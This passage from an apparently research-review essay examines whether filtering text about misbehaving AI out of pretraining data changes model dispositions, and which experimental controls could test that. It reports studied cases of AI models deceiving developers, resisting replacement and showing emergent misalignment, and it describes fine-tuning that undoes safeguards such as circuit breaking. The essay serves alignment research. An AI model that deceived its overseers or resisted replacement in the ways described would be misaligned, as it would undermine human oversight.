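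- Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer between small models with different starting weights and data order, but it was usually tiny. The student's preference exceeded that of every control in 19 percent of runs, and the median increase in those runs was 0.8 percentage points. When teacher and student were the same model, the figures were 97 percent and 35.3 points.

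Some traits have passed between model families through ordinary prose. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that this prose still had faint traces of the transferred preference, which people and language models could often spot. In those cases, the filter had missed some of the target text.

A model is unlikely to acquire much from web text through subliminal learning during pretraining. People wrote much of that text, many different models wrote the rest, and the new model starts from random weights that it shares with none of them. The risk is greater when developers train a model on text written by another copy of it. Tice and colleagues added documents written by other models to their corpora, so subliminal learning probably had little effect on their results.

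The strength of the transfer also depends on the training method. Feng and colleagues trained student models on about 26,000 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student named the cat as its favourite animal 3 percent of the time when training could change all its weights, but 87 percent of the time when training was limited to a very restricted kind of update. Pretraining changes all the weights, which might weaken the transfer, but it also uses vastly more text, and the transfer was stronger with more distinct examples.

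*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the most complete failure of sample-by-sample filtering. The teacher was a model fine-tuned on bad answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice. The student started from the same original model and wrote its own answers to harmless questions. The teacher scored each word by how likely it would have been to write it, and training pushed the student towards words with higher scores.

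In one version, a language model judged the student's answers before each update and discarded the misaligned or incoherent ones. This removed 15 to 20 percent of the answers and made almost no difference. The table gives the percentage of test answers that were misaligned but coherent.

| Student | With filtering | Without filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 39.6 | 39.3 |
| Qwen | 37.6 | 36.8 |
| OLMo | 33.8 | 34.4 |

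The filter failed because the misalignment came from the teacher's scores, which the filter left in place. In another experiment, the team trained Llama students to match the teacher's scores for each next word in reference solutions to mathematics problems, which the teacher hadn't written. The students gave misaligned answers 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 6.7 percent for the original model. The solutions themselves were surely not the source of the misalignment. Ordinary pretraining has no teacher of this kind, so these results show a risk in copying a misaligned model rather than in filtering a web corpus.

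### What a filtered model could infer about AI

After a filter removes text about AI, the corpus still contains stories of ambitious people, tales of genies and other non-human minds, and accounts of self-interest in economics, biology and history. A model could use them to form an expectation about AI, much as GPT-3.5 identified Paris. It has learned from the stories how ambitious characters behave, so it only needs enough clues to infer that an AI is such a character. A neutral article about a program that pursues goals and can be switched off might be one clue, and the test prompt might supply others.

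A broad filter has an advantage over a narrow one because it also removes harmless text that could serve as clues. The blocklist that Tice and colleagues used removed most text about AI of any kind, and therefore most of the clues. A filter that removed only stories of misbehaving AI would keep neutral articles about AI, and a model might infer the missing character from them.

Tice and colleagues' Filtered model did not infer enough from other text to make up for what the filter removed, unless its lower misalignment rate was due to chance or a side effect of the filter. A larger model might infer more, in which case filtering should have less effect as models grow.

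Nearly all the evidence for these kinds of inference comes from fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned only on thousands of examples about five cities, whereas in pretraining the clues about any one subject are scattered among hundreds of millions of documents. Treutlein and colleagues think the irrelevant text in pretraining could make inference harder, but the greater variety of relevant text could help. Most of the experiments also started with a model already trained as an assistant, so it had a character for fine-tuning to shift, while a model in pretraining is still learning what characters there are.

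A filtered model could have a high misalignment rate because it built an AI character from other text, because the filter missed some documents, or because the model understood the questions poorly. To test the first explanation, researchers would have to change the other text and see whether the model's behaviour as an AI changes. For example, they could pretrain one model on the full filtered corpus, one on the corpus without stories about ambitious people, and one on the corpus without an equal amount of other fiction. If removing the stories lowered the misalignment rate and removing the other fiction did not, the model was probably applying what it had learned about people to AIs.

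An invented kind of being would make a cleaner test, because no documents about it could have survived the filter. Researchers could make up two names and add harmless documents about each to a pretraining corpus. The documents would give beings with the first name the habits and surroundings of scheming courtiers in other stories, and beings with the second name those of loyal nurses. None of the added documents would show either kind of being scheming or refusing to scheme. The researchers would then tell the trained model that it is one of these beings and that its makers plan to replace it. If the model resisted more often under the first name, and the pattern reversed in a second model trained with the names swapped, the models must have inferred the difference from harmless text.

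Researchers could run a rougher test without further training by using a model trained only on old text. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes talkie, the model with a cutoff of 1930, as one of the largest of its kind, trained on 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, patents and other documents. Researchers could explain to talkie what an AI is and put it in the scenarios Tice and colleagues used. They would need the base model, since the conversational version may have learned how an assistant behaves from its conversation training. Even then, a misaligned answer could come from the modern text that leaked into the corpus, or from fiction already available in 1930, such as *Frankenstein* and a play about a robot uprising.

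## Can removed content come back through the prompt or later training?

A filtered model doesn't have to infer the removed content if the prompt or later training data supplies it. In *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025; ICLR 2026), O'Brien and colleagues tested both routes. They had filtered out knowledge rather than a disposition, so they could tell whether the content had come back by checking whether the model answered more questions correctly.

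The knowledge was biology that is harmless in itself but serves as a stand-in for dangerous expertise. The team was concerned about models with public weights, because anyone can download and train them further, and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning are usually enough to undo safeguards added after pretraining. They wanted to know whether a model that had never learned the material would be harder to retrain.

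### The two-stage filter

For the first stage, a language model extracted technical terms from scientific papers that experts had labelled as target text, producing a blocklist of about 6,000 terms. Any document containing at least two of these terms went to the second stage, a classifier fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents. Running both stages added less than 1 percent to the compute used for training.

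O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They compared an unfiltered model with models trained on two filtered versions of this data:

- The strong filter used only the blocklist and removed every document it flagged. These made up 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of the midtraining documents.
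- The weak filter did the same in pretraining, but in midtraining it removed a flagged document only if the classifier also rejected it. This lowered the share of midtraining documents removed to 4.96 percent.

With the weak filter, the team replaced the removed midtraining documents with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the amount of scientific text about the same. The filtered models repeated a small part of their data so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

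Both filters removed much more than the target text because the team preferred removing too much to removing too little. The classifier rejected any document that scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. The team also made a version with a threshold of 0.5, which removed only 0.94 percent of the pretraining documents. By the 0.5 threshold, about eight in nine of the documents that the blocklist alone removed from pretraining would count as harmless.

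### What the filtered models didn't know

The table gives percent accuracy. The first column covers multiple-choice questions, excluding those that other models could answer from the options alone. For the second, the team measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without presenting the options together. Guessing would give 25 percent in either of these columns. The last column averages four tests of general knowledge and language.

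| Model | Target knowledge, multiple choice | Target knowledge, answers scored separately | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

When the model couldn't compare the options, filtering removed nearly all of its advantage over guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, the weak-filter model kept half of that advantage. The two tests used somewhat different questions, but the most likely reason for the difference is that options shown side by side still contain clues, even after the team removed the most obvious cases. A multiple-choice test can therefore make a model seem to know more than it does.

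On one test of general ability, predicting the last word of a passage, the unfiltered model scored 47.1 percent and the weak-filter model scored 54.1. There is no obvious reason why removing biology would help with this. Of the four filtered models for which the team reports this score, the two whose midtraining data had gone through the classifier scored 54.1 and 51.8, while the other two scored between 47 and 49. The replacement documents may have caused the improvement, though it could also be chance.

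### Fine-tuning on the removed subject

The team then tried to add the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for two passes on the labelled papers, which included the sources of the test questions. This took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Every model improved, but the filtered ones still scored noticeably lower than the unfiltered model.

For comparison, the team applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. After only a little fine-tuning on the papers, the model with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles also weakened the safeguard quickly, but it did not improve the filtered models. Wikipedia articles on general subjects could hardly have taught a model this biology, so the model with circuit breaking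 must have had the knowledge all along, while the filtered models apparently did not.

Some of the filtered models' resistance may come from the harmless documents that the blocklist removed. A model that knows less general biology would probably learn less from an advanced paper. If so, the experiment shows how hard it is to restore the target knowledge along with the background biology, and a more precise filter that kept the harmless documents might give less protection.

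O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run thousands more, so they expect the main obstacle to overcoming the protection to be finding good training data. The papers and test questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to assemble. This obstacle hardly exists for a disposition, because text about misbehaving AI is free and plentiful. Developers may even add some of it to later training accidentally.

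An experiment by the same team suggests that later text can raise a filtered model's score without containing the removed content. The researchers used a language model to rewrite the labelled papers so that they were wrong, then added the false versions to midtraining, hoping to make the filtered model harder to retrain. Instead, training on the false papers often raised its score on the target questions. The team suspects that the papers familiarised the model with the subject, which helped it exploit clues in the test.

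### The open-book test

To test whether removed content can come back through the prompt, the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 labelled papers. Each question had to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The models answered each question once without the abstract (closed-book) and once with it in the prompt (open-book).

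O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered model scored close to chance without the abstract and nearly matched the unfiltered model with it. They suggest that a small difference remained because the best answers draw on both the prompt and what a model already knows.

Filtering had therefore removed the facts but not the ability to use them. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstracts. But when the team fine-tuned the models on the papers before providing the abstracts, every combination of defences failed.

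The open-book condition is also realistic, because many deployed models can search the web. A developer who filters out a subject can't assume that a model with a search tool will be ignorant of it. Likewise, a model trained without any text about misbehaving AI could find an essay on the subject in seconds.

### A misalignment question is partly an open-book question

In the question about designing a successor, Tice and colleagues give the model values of its own and a way to pass them on while deceiving its evaluators. The misaligned option also includes a reason, which is that this "preserves continuity of purpose across AI generations". A model that had never come across the idea of a deceptive AI would have the main elements of that idea by the end of the question.

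Removed content can come back through the questions even without a system prompt. The post-trained models answered the same questions, which still mention "your successor model" and the goals specified by "your developers". One of the four wordings also includes an instruction to choose the option that "most aligns with your preferences", which suggests that the model has preferences.

The comparison with the biology test is limited, however, because the abstract in that test contains the right answer, so a model that can read it should do well. The misalignment question contains both answers and doesn't directly indicate which one an AI would pick. It brings back the idea that an AI could deceive its developers, but not the claim that AIs usually do. If the removed text matters mainly because it teaches models what to expect of AIs, much of the effect of removing it should survive this kind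 of prompt. The results for Tice and colleagues' base models fit this account. On the Articles questions, a gap of 13.8 points remained between the Unfiltered and Filtered models even though both had read the same descriptions.

A test that offers a model two options, one of them misaligned, can't show whether the model would come up with the misaligned action unprompted. Suppose that, when told it will be replaced, an unfiltered model considers deceiving its developers half the time and a filtered model considers it 5 percent of the time. If each model acts on the idea in 40 percent of the cases where it comes up, the unfiltered model would deceive its developers 20 percent of the time and the filtered one 2 percent. But if the test listed deception as an option, both models would choose it 40 percent of the time, and the test would show no effect of filtering.

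The relevant figure depends on how people will use the model. If nothing in its tasks suggests deception, the test would greatly overstate the risk from the filtered model. If it reads emails about its own replacement, or articles about AIs that resisted being replaced, the test may be more accurate.

The prompt could also create a tendency instead of just describing an option. In most stories, a character who learns of a threat and has a secret way out uses it. A filtered model that has read thousands of such stories about people might continue the pattern, and its misaligned answer would then reflect the conventions of fiction more than what the model expects of AIs.

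### What post-training puts back

Tice and colleagues filtered the pretraining and midtraining data but gave every model the same post-training. The example conversations and repeated multiple-choice questions used in post-training came to about 4 billion tokens over two passes. Roughly 302,000 of the conversations were from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between people and ChatGPT. Another 150,000 were safety examples, and the preference data included 26,000 more safety examples.

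In these conversations, an AI assistant responds to a user. They gave the Filtered model, which had been trained on very little text about AI until then, a concentrated set of examples of how an AI behaves. Some users probably asked the assistant about itself or about the dangers of AI, and its replies would have directly reintroduced part of the removed subject. The safety examples mostly show how to handle dangerous or toxic requests rather than an AI facing shutdown, but they still teach a model that AIs can do harm and that an assistant is supposed to avoid it.

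The gap in misalignment rate between the Unfiltered and Filtered models was smaller after post-training. The table shows the Unfiltered model's rate minus the Filtered model's, in percentage points.

| Model and prompt | Articles | Textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, told that it is an AI | 13.8 | 17.9 |
| Post-trained, no system prompt | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Post-trained, "You are an AI assistant" | 9.6 | 13.1 |
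| Post-trained, "You are a helpful AI assistant" | 7.8 | 10.8 |
| Post-trained, "helpful, honest, and harmless" | 5.8 | 8.2 |

More than half of the reduction in the second row disappears when the system prompt says the model is an AI assistant. In the third row, which is the fairest comparison with the base models, the gap is about 70 percent of its original size. Post-training seems to have reduced the gap less than the results without a system prompt suggest.

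The remaining reduction, 4 to 5 points on each set of questions, has several possible explanations. Post-training may have corrected a bad disposition in the Unfiltered model, which would lower that model's rate. This fits the Articles questions, where the Unfiltered model's rate fell by almost 4 points and the Filtered model's rate barely changed. Or the conversations may have given the Filtered model some of the expectations about AI that the filter had kept from it, which would raise its rate. This fits the Textbook questions, where the Filtered model's rate rose by 4 points and the Unfiltered model's rate barely changed.

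A rise in the Filtered model's rate isn't good evidence that AI text had come back, though. The model trained throughout on extra text about well-behaved AI had never lacked text about AI, yet it also got worse on the Articles questions, going from 9.2 percent before post-training to 12.4 percent after it with the same system prompt. Tice and colleagues attribute this rise to the safety examples in post-training, which cover different risks from those in their documents. These examples could have affected the Filtered model too.

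Changes of this size could also be due to chance, since the team trained each model only once. The team also worded the questions differently for the base and post-trained models, and post-training may have changed how many of the questions each model understood.

The researchers could have avoided part of this problem by also removing conversations that discuss AI risk from the post-training data. But they can't turn a model into an AI assistant without showing it how an AI assistant behaves. If they want to test the finished assistant for a disposition that concerns AI, post-training will inevitably reintroduce some of the kind of content they filtered out.

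### Training after post-training

Tice and colleagues also found that the differences in alignment between their models persisted after fine-tuning on harmless data meant to improve capabilities. Similarly, in the biology experiment, fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles restored none of what the filtered models had lost. The persistence also fits earlier research that Tice and colleagues cite, which found that language models resist further training and tend to revert to behaviour learned in pretraining.

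Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing code with hidden security flaws, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues tested whether alignment pretraining, their term for shaping a model's dispositions through its pretraining data, would reduce emergent misalignment, and found that it did not.

This is a serious limit on alignment pretraining as a safeguard, but it is weaker evidence about where dispositions come from. A model could become broadly misaligned after harmful fine-tuning whether or not its pretraining data described misbehaving AI, because text about villains and criminals may be enough for it to infer what sort of character writes sabotaged code. Pretraining text about AI could still have determined how the model behaved before that fine-tuning. In the biology experiment, resistance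 to fine-tuning was also evidence about what the model had learned in pretraining, since a model that can't easily relearn a fact probably never knew it. Dispositions are different because a model can acquire one quickly even if it didn't have it before.

Later training can also hide a tendency without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good chat behaviour. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but the rate was about ten times as high (0.41 percent) when the prompt resembled a coding task. When they instead mixed the two kinds of data, with insecure code making up 20 percent, the rate was below 0.4 percent on ordinary prompts and 22.3 percent on the coding ones.

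Tice and colleagues' Unfiltered model had a higher misalignment rate when its system prompt described it only as an AI assistant, so the words "AI assistant" could be a cue of this kind.

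## Which controls can tell these explanations apart?

Several explanations can fit a single difference between one filtered and one unfiltered model. To tell them apart, researchers have to train more models, each on a corpus that differs from the others in one known way, and check that every model understands the test.

### Removing other text instead

The simplest control removes the same amount of text at random. Tice and colleagues' blocklist removed 46.5 billion tokens of pretraining text, so they would remove 46.5 billion random tokens instead, refill the corpus in the same way, and train another model on it. If that model's misalignment rate matched the Unfiltered model's, neither the loss of data nor the repetition could explain the Filtered model's lower rate.

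Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, used this control in fine-tuning. Their system reads a dataset, predicts which kinds of misbehaviour it will cause, and helps a classifier remove the examples responsible. They tried it on 1,000 conversations from the public UltraChat dataset and measured how much fine-tuning raised the share of misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions. They also fine-tuned each model on a random half of the conversations. On three of the four models, the random half raised that share more than any other version of the data, including the full set.

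The random half was a poor match for the filter, which had removed only 244 conversations, so the team added a control that removed 244 conversations at random. The table shows how many percentage points fine-tuning added to the rate of misaligned answers.

| Model | Nothing removed | 244 removed by the filter | 244 removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
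| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

On GPT-4.1, the filter seemed to help a little, but removing random conversations helped more. Without that control, the team could have credited the filter with choosing the right conversations. The team treats a shift of about half a point as too small to matter in practice, though, and only the Qwen differences are clearly larger.

Random removal leaves the mix of subjects unchanged, so it can't show the effects of changing that mix. For example, in *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov and colleagues removed biology articles from Wikipedia and trained models for the usual number of steps. The filtered models predicted articles on culture, geography and history better than the model trained on everything, because they had spent more of their training on those subjects.

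Researchers can test for this kind of effect by removing harmless documents outside the target category that resemble the flagged ones in length, source, date and subject, much as Dai and colleagues matched sentences by length and word frequency. For text about AI, these might be articles about other kinds of software. If removing them lowers the misalignment rate as much as the filter does, the cause is probably something the two groups of documents share.

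It is hard to decide how closely the control documents should match the target text. Loosely matched documents may lack the feature that caused the change. Very closely matched documents may teach the same lesson as the target text, as stories about treacherous genies might. Removing those could lower the misalignment rate even if stories about treacherous machines also raise it.

### Splitting up what the filter removed

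Researchers can test the filter's side effects more directly by removing only the documents it flagged wrongly, as in the earlier example with articles about business risk.

Returning the target documents to the filtered corpus sounds like a separate control, but it produces the same corpus as removing only the wrongly flagged documents, provided the replacement text is the same. The team therefore needs four corpora: the full one, one without the flagged target documents (T), one without the wrongly flagged documents (W), and one without either. Write Y for the average misalignment rate, with a subscript for what is missing. Removing the target documents lowers the rate by Y(full) − Y(−T) when the harmless documents are present, and by Y(−W) − Y(−TW) when they are absent. The difference between these two effects is

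[Y(−W) − Y(−TW)] − [Y(full) − Y(−T)]

This difference is zero if the two groups act independently and positive if each makes up for the loss of the other. In the second case, a team that removed only one group would underestimate that group's influence. Estimating the difference as precisely as a single effect takes twice as many runs of each kind, because the difference includes the chance variation of four averages instead of two.

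Returning text is still useful for varying how much of it the model sees. Researchers can also return it late, by briefly training the filtered model further on the target documents, which takes far less compute than another pretraining run. But the invented documents that Tice and colleagues added had a much larger effect late in training than when spread throughout, so returning the original text late could exaggerate its influence. A second model should get the wrongly removed documents at the same point, since any unusual text might have a larger effect then.

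If the misalignment rate returns to its earlier level, the text that was added back was enough to raise it in that corpus. The full corpus may also contain other text that would have raised it.

### Several filter strengths

A model can keep a disposition after filtering because the filter missed some of the documents it targeted or because other text teaches the disposition. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right by testing a single filter strength. They can instead filter at several strengths and estimate how many targeted documents remain at each. If those documents sustain the disposition, it should weaken once few enough remain.

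A stricter filter also removes more harmless text, and that loss could explain a fall in the misalignment rate at the strictest setting. To check, the team can train one model on the most heavily filtered corpus with a few hundred target documents put back, and another on the same corpus with an equal number of harmless documents put back. If the rate doesn't fall at any setting, the few target documents left at the strictest setting could still be enough to cause the misalignment.

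### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A more precise filter leaves fewer side effects to control for. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens to try to prevent models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from learning medicine while keeping related knowledge such as biology. A token filter can remove a single sentence on vaccines from an article about farming, whereas a document filter has to keep or drop the whole article.

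One filtering experiment compared dropping whole documents with two other methods, loss masking and token removal. In loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. Token removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it. Loss masking keeps the surrounding text coherent, but the model may still learn something about medicine by using the medical tokens to predict the words around them.

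Rathi and Radford labelled the tokens with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They labelled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, or if it activated one and was next to a token already labelled medical. They then used these labels to train a classifier that needs much less compute, and ran it on the whole corpus. Its F1 score was 0.89 on web text it had not been trained on.

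The main comparison of precision used models with 521 million parameters, trained after removing between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens. For the same loss of medical knowledge, models trained with token filtering predicted biology papers better than models trained with document filtering.

They expressed the effect on medicine as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

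At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering. The model trained with token removal therefore predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the compute. The 7,000-fold figure is probably an extrapolation, because the largest model used only about 870 times as much compute as the smallest if training compute grows with the square of model size, as it does under the training rule used in the experiments.

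The 1.8-billion-parameter models trained on filtered data scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology, but not in other sciences or the humanities. The slowdown grew with model size, but Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses.

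When the researchers flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective, though further increases did less harm. A very low threshold could compensate, but the models then did worse on other subjects and had to be larger to make up for the loss. Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents filtered only slightly worse than those trained on labels for individual tokens.

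Loss masking would suit a filtering ablation because, like the method Minder and colleagues used, it needs no replacement text. But it is hard to decide which tokens express a disposition. In "The AI waited until the engineers had gone home, then copied its files", no single word expresses the misalignment. If a team masked only the second half, the model would still learn to predict an AI that waits to be alone. Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to stories about misaligned AI, but they did not test this.

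### Confining the target text to part of the network

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, leaves the target text in the corpus but controls which weights learn from it. Shilov and colleagues developed a version in *Beyond Data Filtering* that works even when many target documents have no label. They reserve a small part of the network for the target text and treat each document according to its label:

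- A document labelled as target text updates only the reserved weights.
- A document labelled as harmless updates only the other weights, with the reserved ones switched off.
- An unlabelled document can update all the weights.

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. The method still works when some target text is unlabelled because the reserved weights soon specialise in the target text. The researchers measured how strongly different texts would change each part of the network and found that unlabelled target text would mostly change the reserved part.

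They tested this with a 64-million-parameter model on their mix of English and Spanish stories, in which Spanish is the target. To measure how much Spanish reached the rest of the network, they also trained ordinary models on all the English stories and increasing amounts of Spanish. This gave them a curve from the amount of Spanish text to the resulting skill, which is the kind of curve that returning target text in stages would produce for a disposition. They then calculated

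leakage = Spanish tokens that would give an ordinary model the same skill / unlabelled Spanish tokens

With 20 percent of the Spanish text unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the reserved weights were removed, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is 0.7 percent as many. This percentage, called leakage, stayed between 0.5 and 2 percent with up to 40 percent of the Spanish text unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models. An ordinary filter has a leakage of 100 percent by definition.

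The Wikipedia experiment used a 254-million-parameter model and real labelling errors. Wikipedia's own classifier gave each article one topic, so biology inside an article on medicine was not labelled as biology. The method removed more knowledge of biology than dropping the biology articles did, even when the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment were dropped too. The model trained with the method still predicted articles on those three subjects better than the model trained without them. It needed about 5 or 6 percent more compute than an ordinary model to predict general text equally well.

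The method helps with causal tests because one training run yields two models, one with the reserved weights and one without, so differences in starting weights or document order can't explain a difference between them. However, comparing them shows whether a behaviour depends on the reserved weights, not whether it would have appeared without the target text. In the Wikipedia experiment, 90 percent of the non-biology text was unlabelled and could also have changed those weights. As a control, researchers could reserve an equally large part of the network for an unrelated subject and delete that instead.

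A disposition may also be harder to confine than a language. Stories about treacherous machines resemble stories about treacherous people much more than Spanish resembles English. The reserved weights might learn from both kinds of story, and deleting those weights would then also remove what the model learned from stories about people, which researchers wanted to test separately. Shilov and colleagues tested only small models and measured how well the models predicted text, so nobody yet knows whether the method can confine a disposition.

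### Testing whether the model understands

Researchers also have to check whether a model with a changed score still understands the questions. Without asking it to choose an action, they can ask which option in the same scenarios the developers would prefer, for example, or which would leave the AI running without their knowledge.

If a model is right on a share *a* of such two-option questions and guesses when it doesn't understand, then the share it understands is k = 2a − 1. Rearranging the earlier guessing formula gives its misalignment rate on those questions:

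m = (score − (1 − k)/2) / k

Suppose an unfiltered model has a misalignment rate of 30 percent and answers 95 percent of the comprehension questions correctly, while a filtered model has a misalignment rate of 36 percent and answers 75 percent correctly. After correcting for guessing, the filtered model's misalignment rate on the questions it understands is 22 percent, compared with about 28 percent for the unfiltered model, even though its overall rate is higher. The correction assumes that the models guess evenly, and that a model that understands a scenario well enough to answer one question can also answer the other.

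The comprehension questions have to be demanding. Rathi and Radford found that a simple classifier could use the internal representations of models trained without medicine to separate medical text from other text, almost as well as it could with an unfiltered model. But the same kind of classifier struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. A model trained without text about AI might likewise recognise that a question is about oversight without being able to tell honest cooperation from feigned cooperation.

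### Repeating the training runs

Any of these comparisons can be wrong by chance if the team trains only one model on each corpus. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides evidence about the size of that risk. It adds 45 pretraining runs to the Pythia family of public models, for a total of ten at each of five sizes. The researchers compared the models' performance, internal representations and weights during training, and concluded that training was largely stable "with some exceptions".

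Tice and colleagues cite this research to justify training each model once. The research is reassuring about training in general, but its researchers did not measure a misalignment rate. The exceptions are also a serious problem when each model is trained only once. If one run in ten were unusual, 19 percent of pairs of models would contain at least one unusual model. Tice and colleagues suggest that a different document order may have caused some of the variation in their benchmark scores.

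If single runs vary with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two averages of n runs has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). For a gap of d points to be at least twice that, a team needs

n ≥ 8σ²/d²

With σ at 3 points, detecting a gap of 4 points takes five runs on each corpus, and detecting a gap of 2 points takes 18. Pairing the runs, so that both models in a pair have the same starting weights and document order, can reduce the number of runs needed. Dai and colleagues trained five such pairs for each grammatical pattern. If the choice of sentences had made no difference, the chance of all five pairs favouring the predicted result would have been 1 in 32.

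Repeating the experiment doesn't fix a biased comparison. Training twenty pairs of models with the same imprecise filter would give a very precise estimate of the combined effect of everything the filter removed, but it wouldn't isolate the effect of the content the filter was meant to remove.

### What each explanation predicts

The table compares each model's misalignment rate with that of a model trained on the full corpus. The last column shows the effect of the original filter on the comprehension test. The predictions assume that results are averaged over many runs and that the replacement text has no effect.

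| Explanation | Original filter | Random text removed | Matched harmless text removed | Only wrongly flagged text removed | Only flagged target text removed | Much stricter filter | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target text matters | Changes | Same | Same | Same | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Wrongly removed text matters | Changes | Same | May change | Changes | Same | Changes | Same |
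| Capability fell | Changes | Same | May change | May change | May change | Changes | Falls |
| Survivors suffice | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same | Changes | Same |
| Other text teaches the same | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |

"Only wrongly flagged text removed" also covers returning the target text to the filtered corpus. If capability fell, the results in the middle columns depend on which documents taught the model what it needed to understand the questions.

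The last row is the weakest, because it also fits a disposition that doesn't depend on any of this text. To test that explanation, the team has to remove the suspected other source along with the target text.

To illustrate the row on surviving documents, suppose a corpus of 1,000,000 documents includes 10,000 on misbehaving AI, and about 300 of those are enough to produce the full effect. A team trains five models on each of six corpora. Scores from single runs have a standard deviation of 3 points.

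| Corpus | Target documents left | Misalignment rate | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 10,000 | 40 percent | 90 percent |
| 15,000 random documents removed | 9,850 | 40 percent | 90 percent |
| Original filter (15,000 documents removed) | 2,000 | 40 percent | 90 percent |
| Strict filter | 100 | 31 percent | 90 percent |
| Strict filter, 400 target documents returned | 500 | 40 percent | 90 percent |
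| Strict filter, 400 harmless documents returned | 100 | 31 percent | 90 percent |

With only the original filter, the team would have concluded that the target text had no effect. The strict filter lowers the rate by 9 points, almost five times the standard deviation of the difference between two five-run averages. Comprehension stays the same, so the models haven't started guessing. The strict filter also removes many more harmless documents, but returning 400 target documents restores all 9 points, while returning 400 harmless ones restores none. The target documents that the original filter missed must therefore have kept the rate at 40 percent.

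If the rate had stayed at 40 percent under the strict filter, the team could not have told whether other text taught the disposition or 100 target documents were enough to teach it.

### Controls in the existing experiments

Tice and colleagues kept the amount of training equal, tested general abilities, averaged over several question formats and measured the effects of both removing and adding text. They did not remove an equal amount of random or matched text, split up the flagged documents, try a second filter strength or test whether their own models understood the scenarios. They added documents about well-behaved AI to the filtered corpus but did not put back the natural text they had removed.

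Experiments on toxic or harmful text have used some of the missing controls. Longpre and colleagues removed the least toxic documents as a comparison, Li and colleagues varied the amount of toxic text and repeated their runs, and Minder and colleagues avoided replacement text. No published experiment on a disposition appears to have removed the target documents and the wrongly flagged ones separately.

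Cost is the main obstacle. At the $35,000 per model that Tice and colleagues estimate, five runs on each of the four corpora from the splitting test would cost $700,000. A cheaper version would start with their Filtered model from before midtraining and add back different parts of the removed text during midtraining. Midtraining uses about a tenth of the tokens, so 20 runs might cost around $65,000 if cost is proportional to tokens. This would measure only the effect of text in midtraining, but it would use natural documents, and the repeated runs would give the first estimate of how much these misalignment rates vary by chance.
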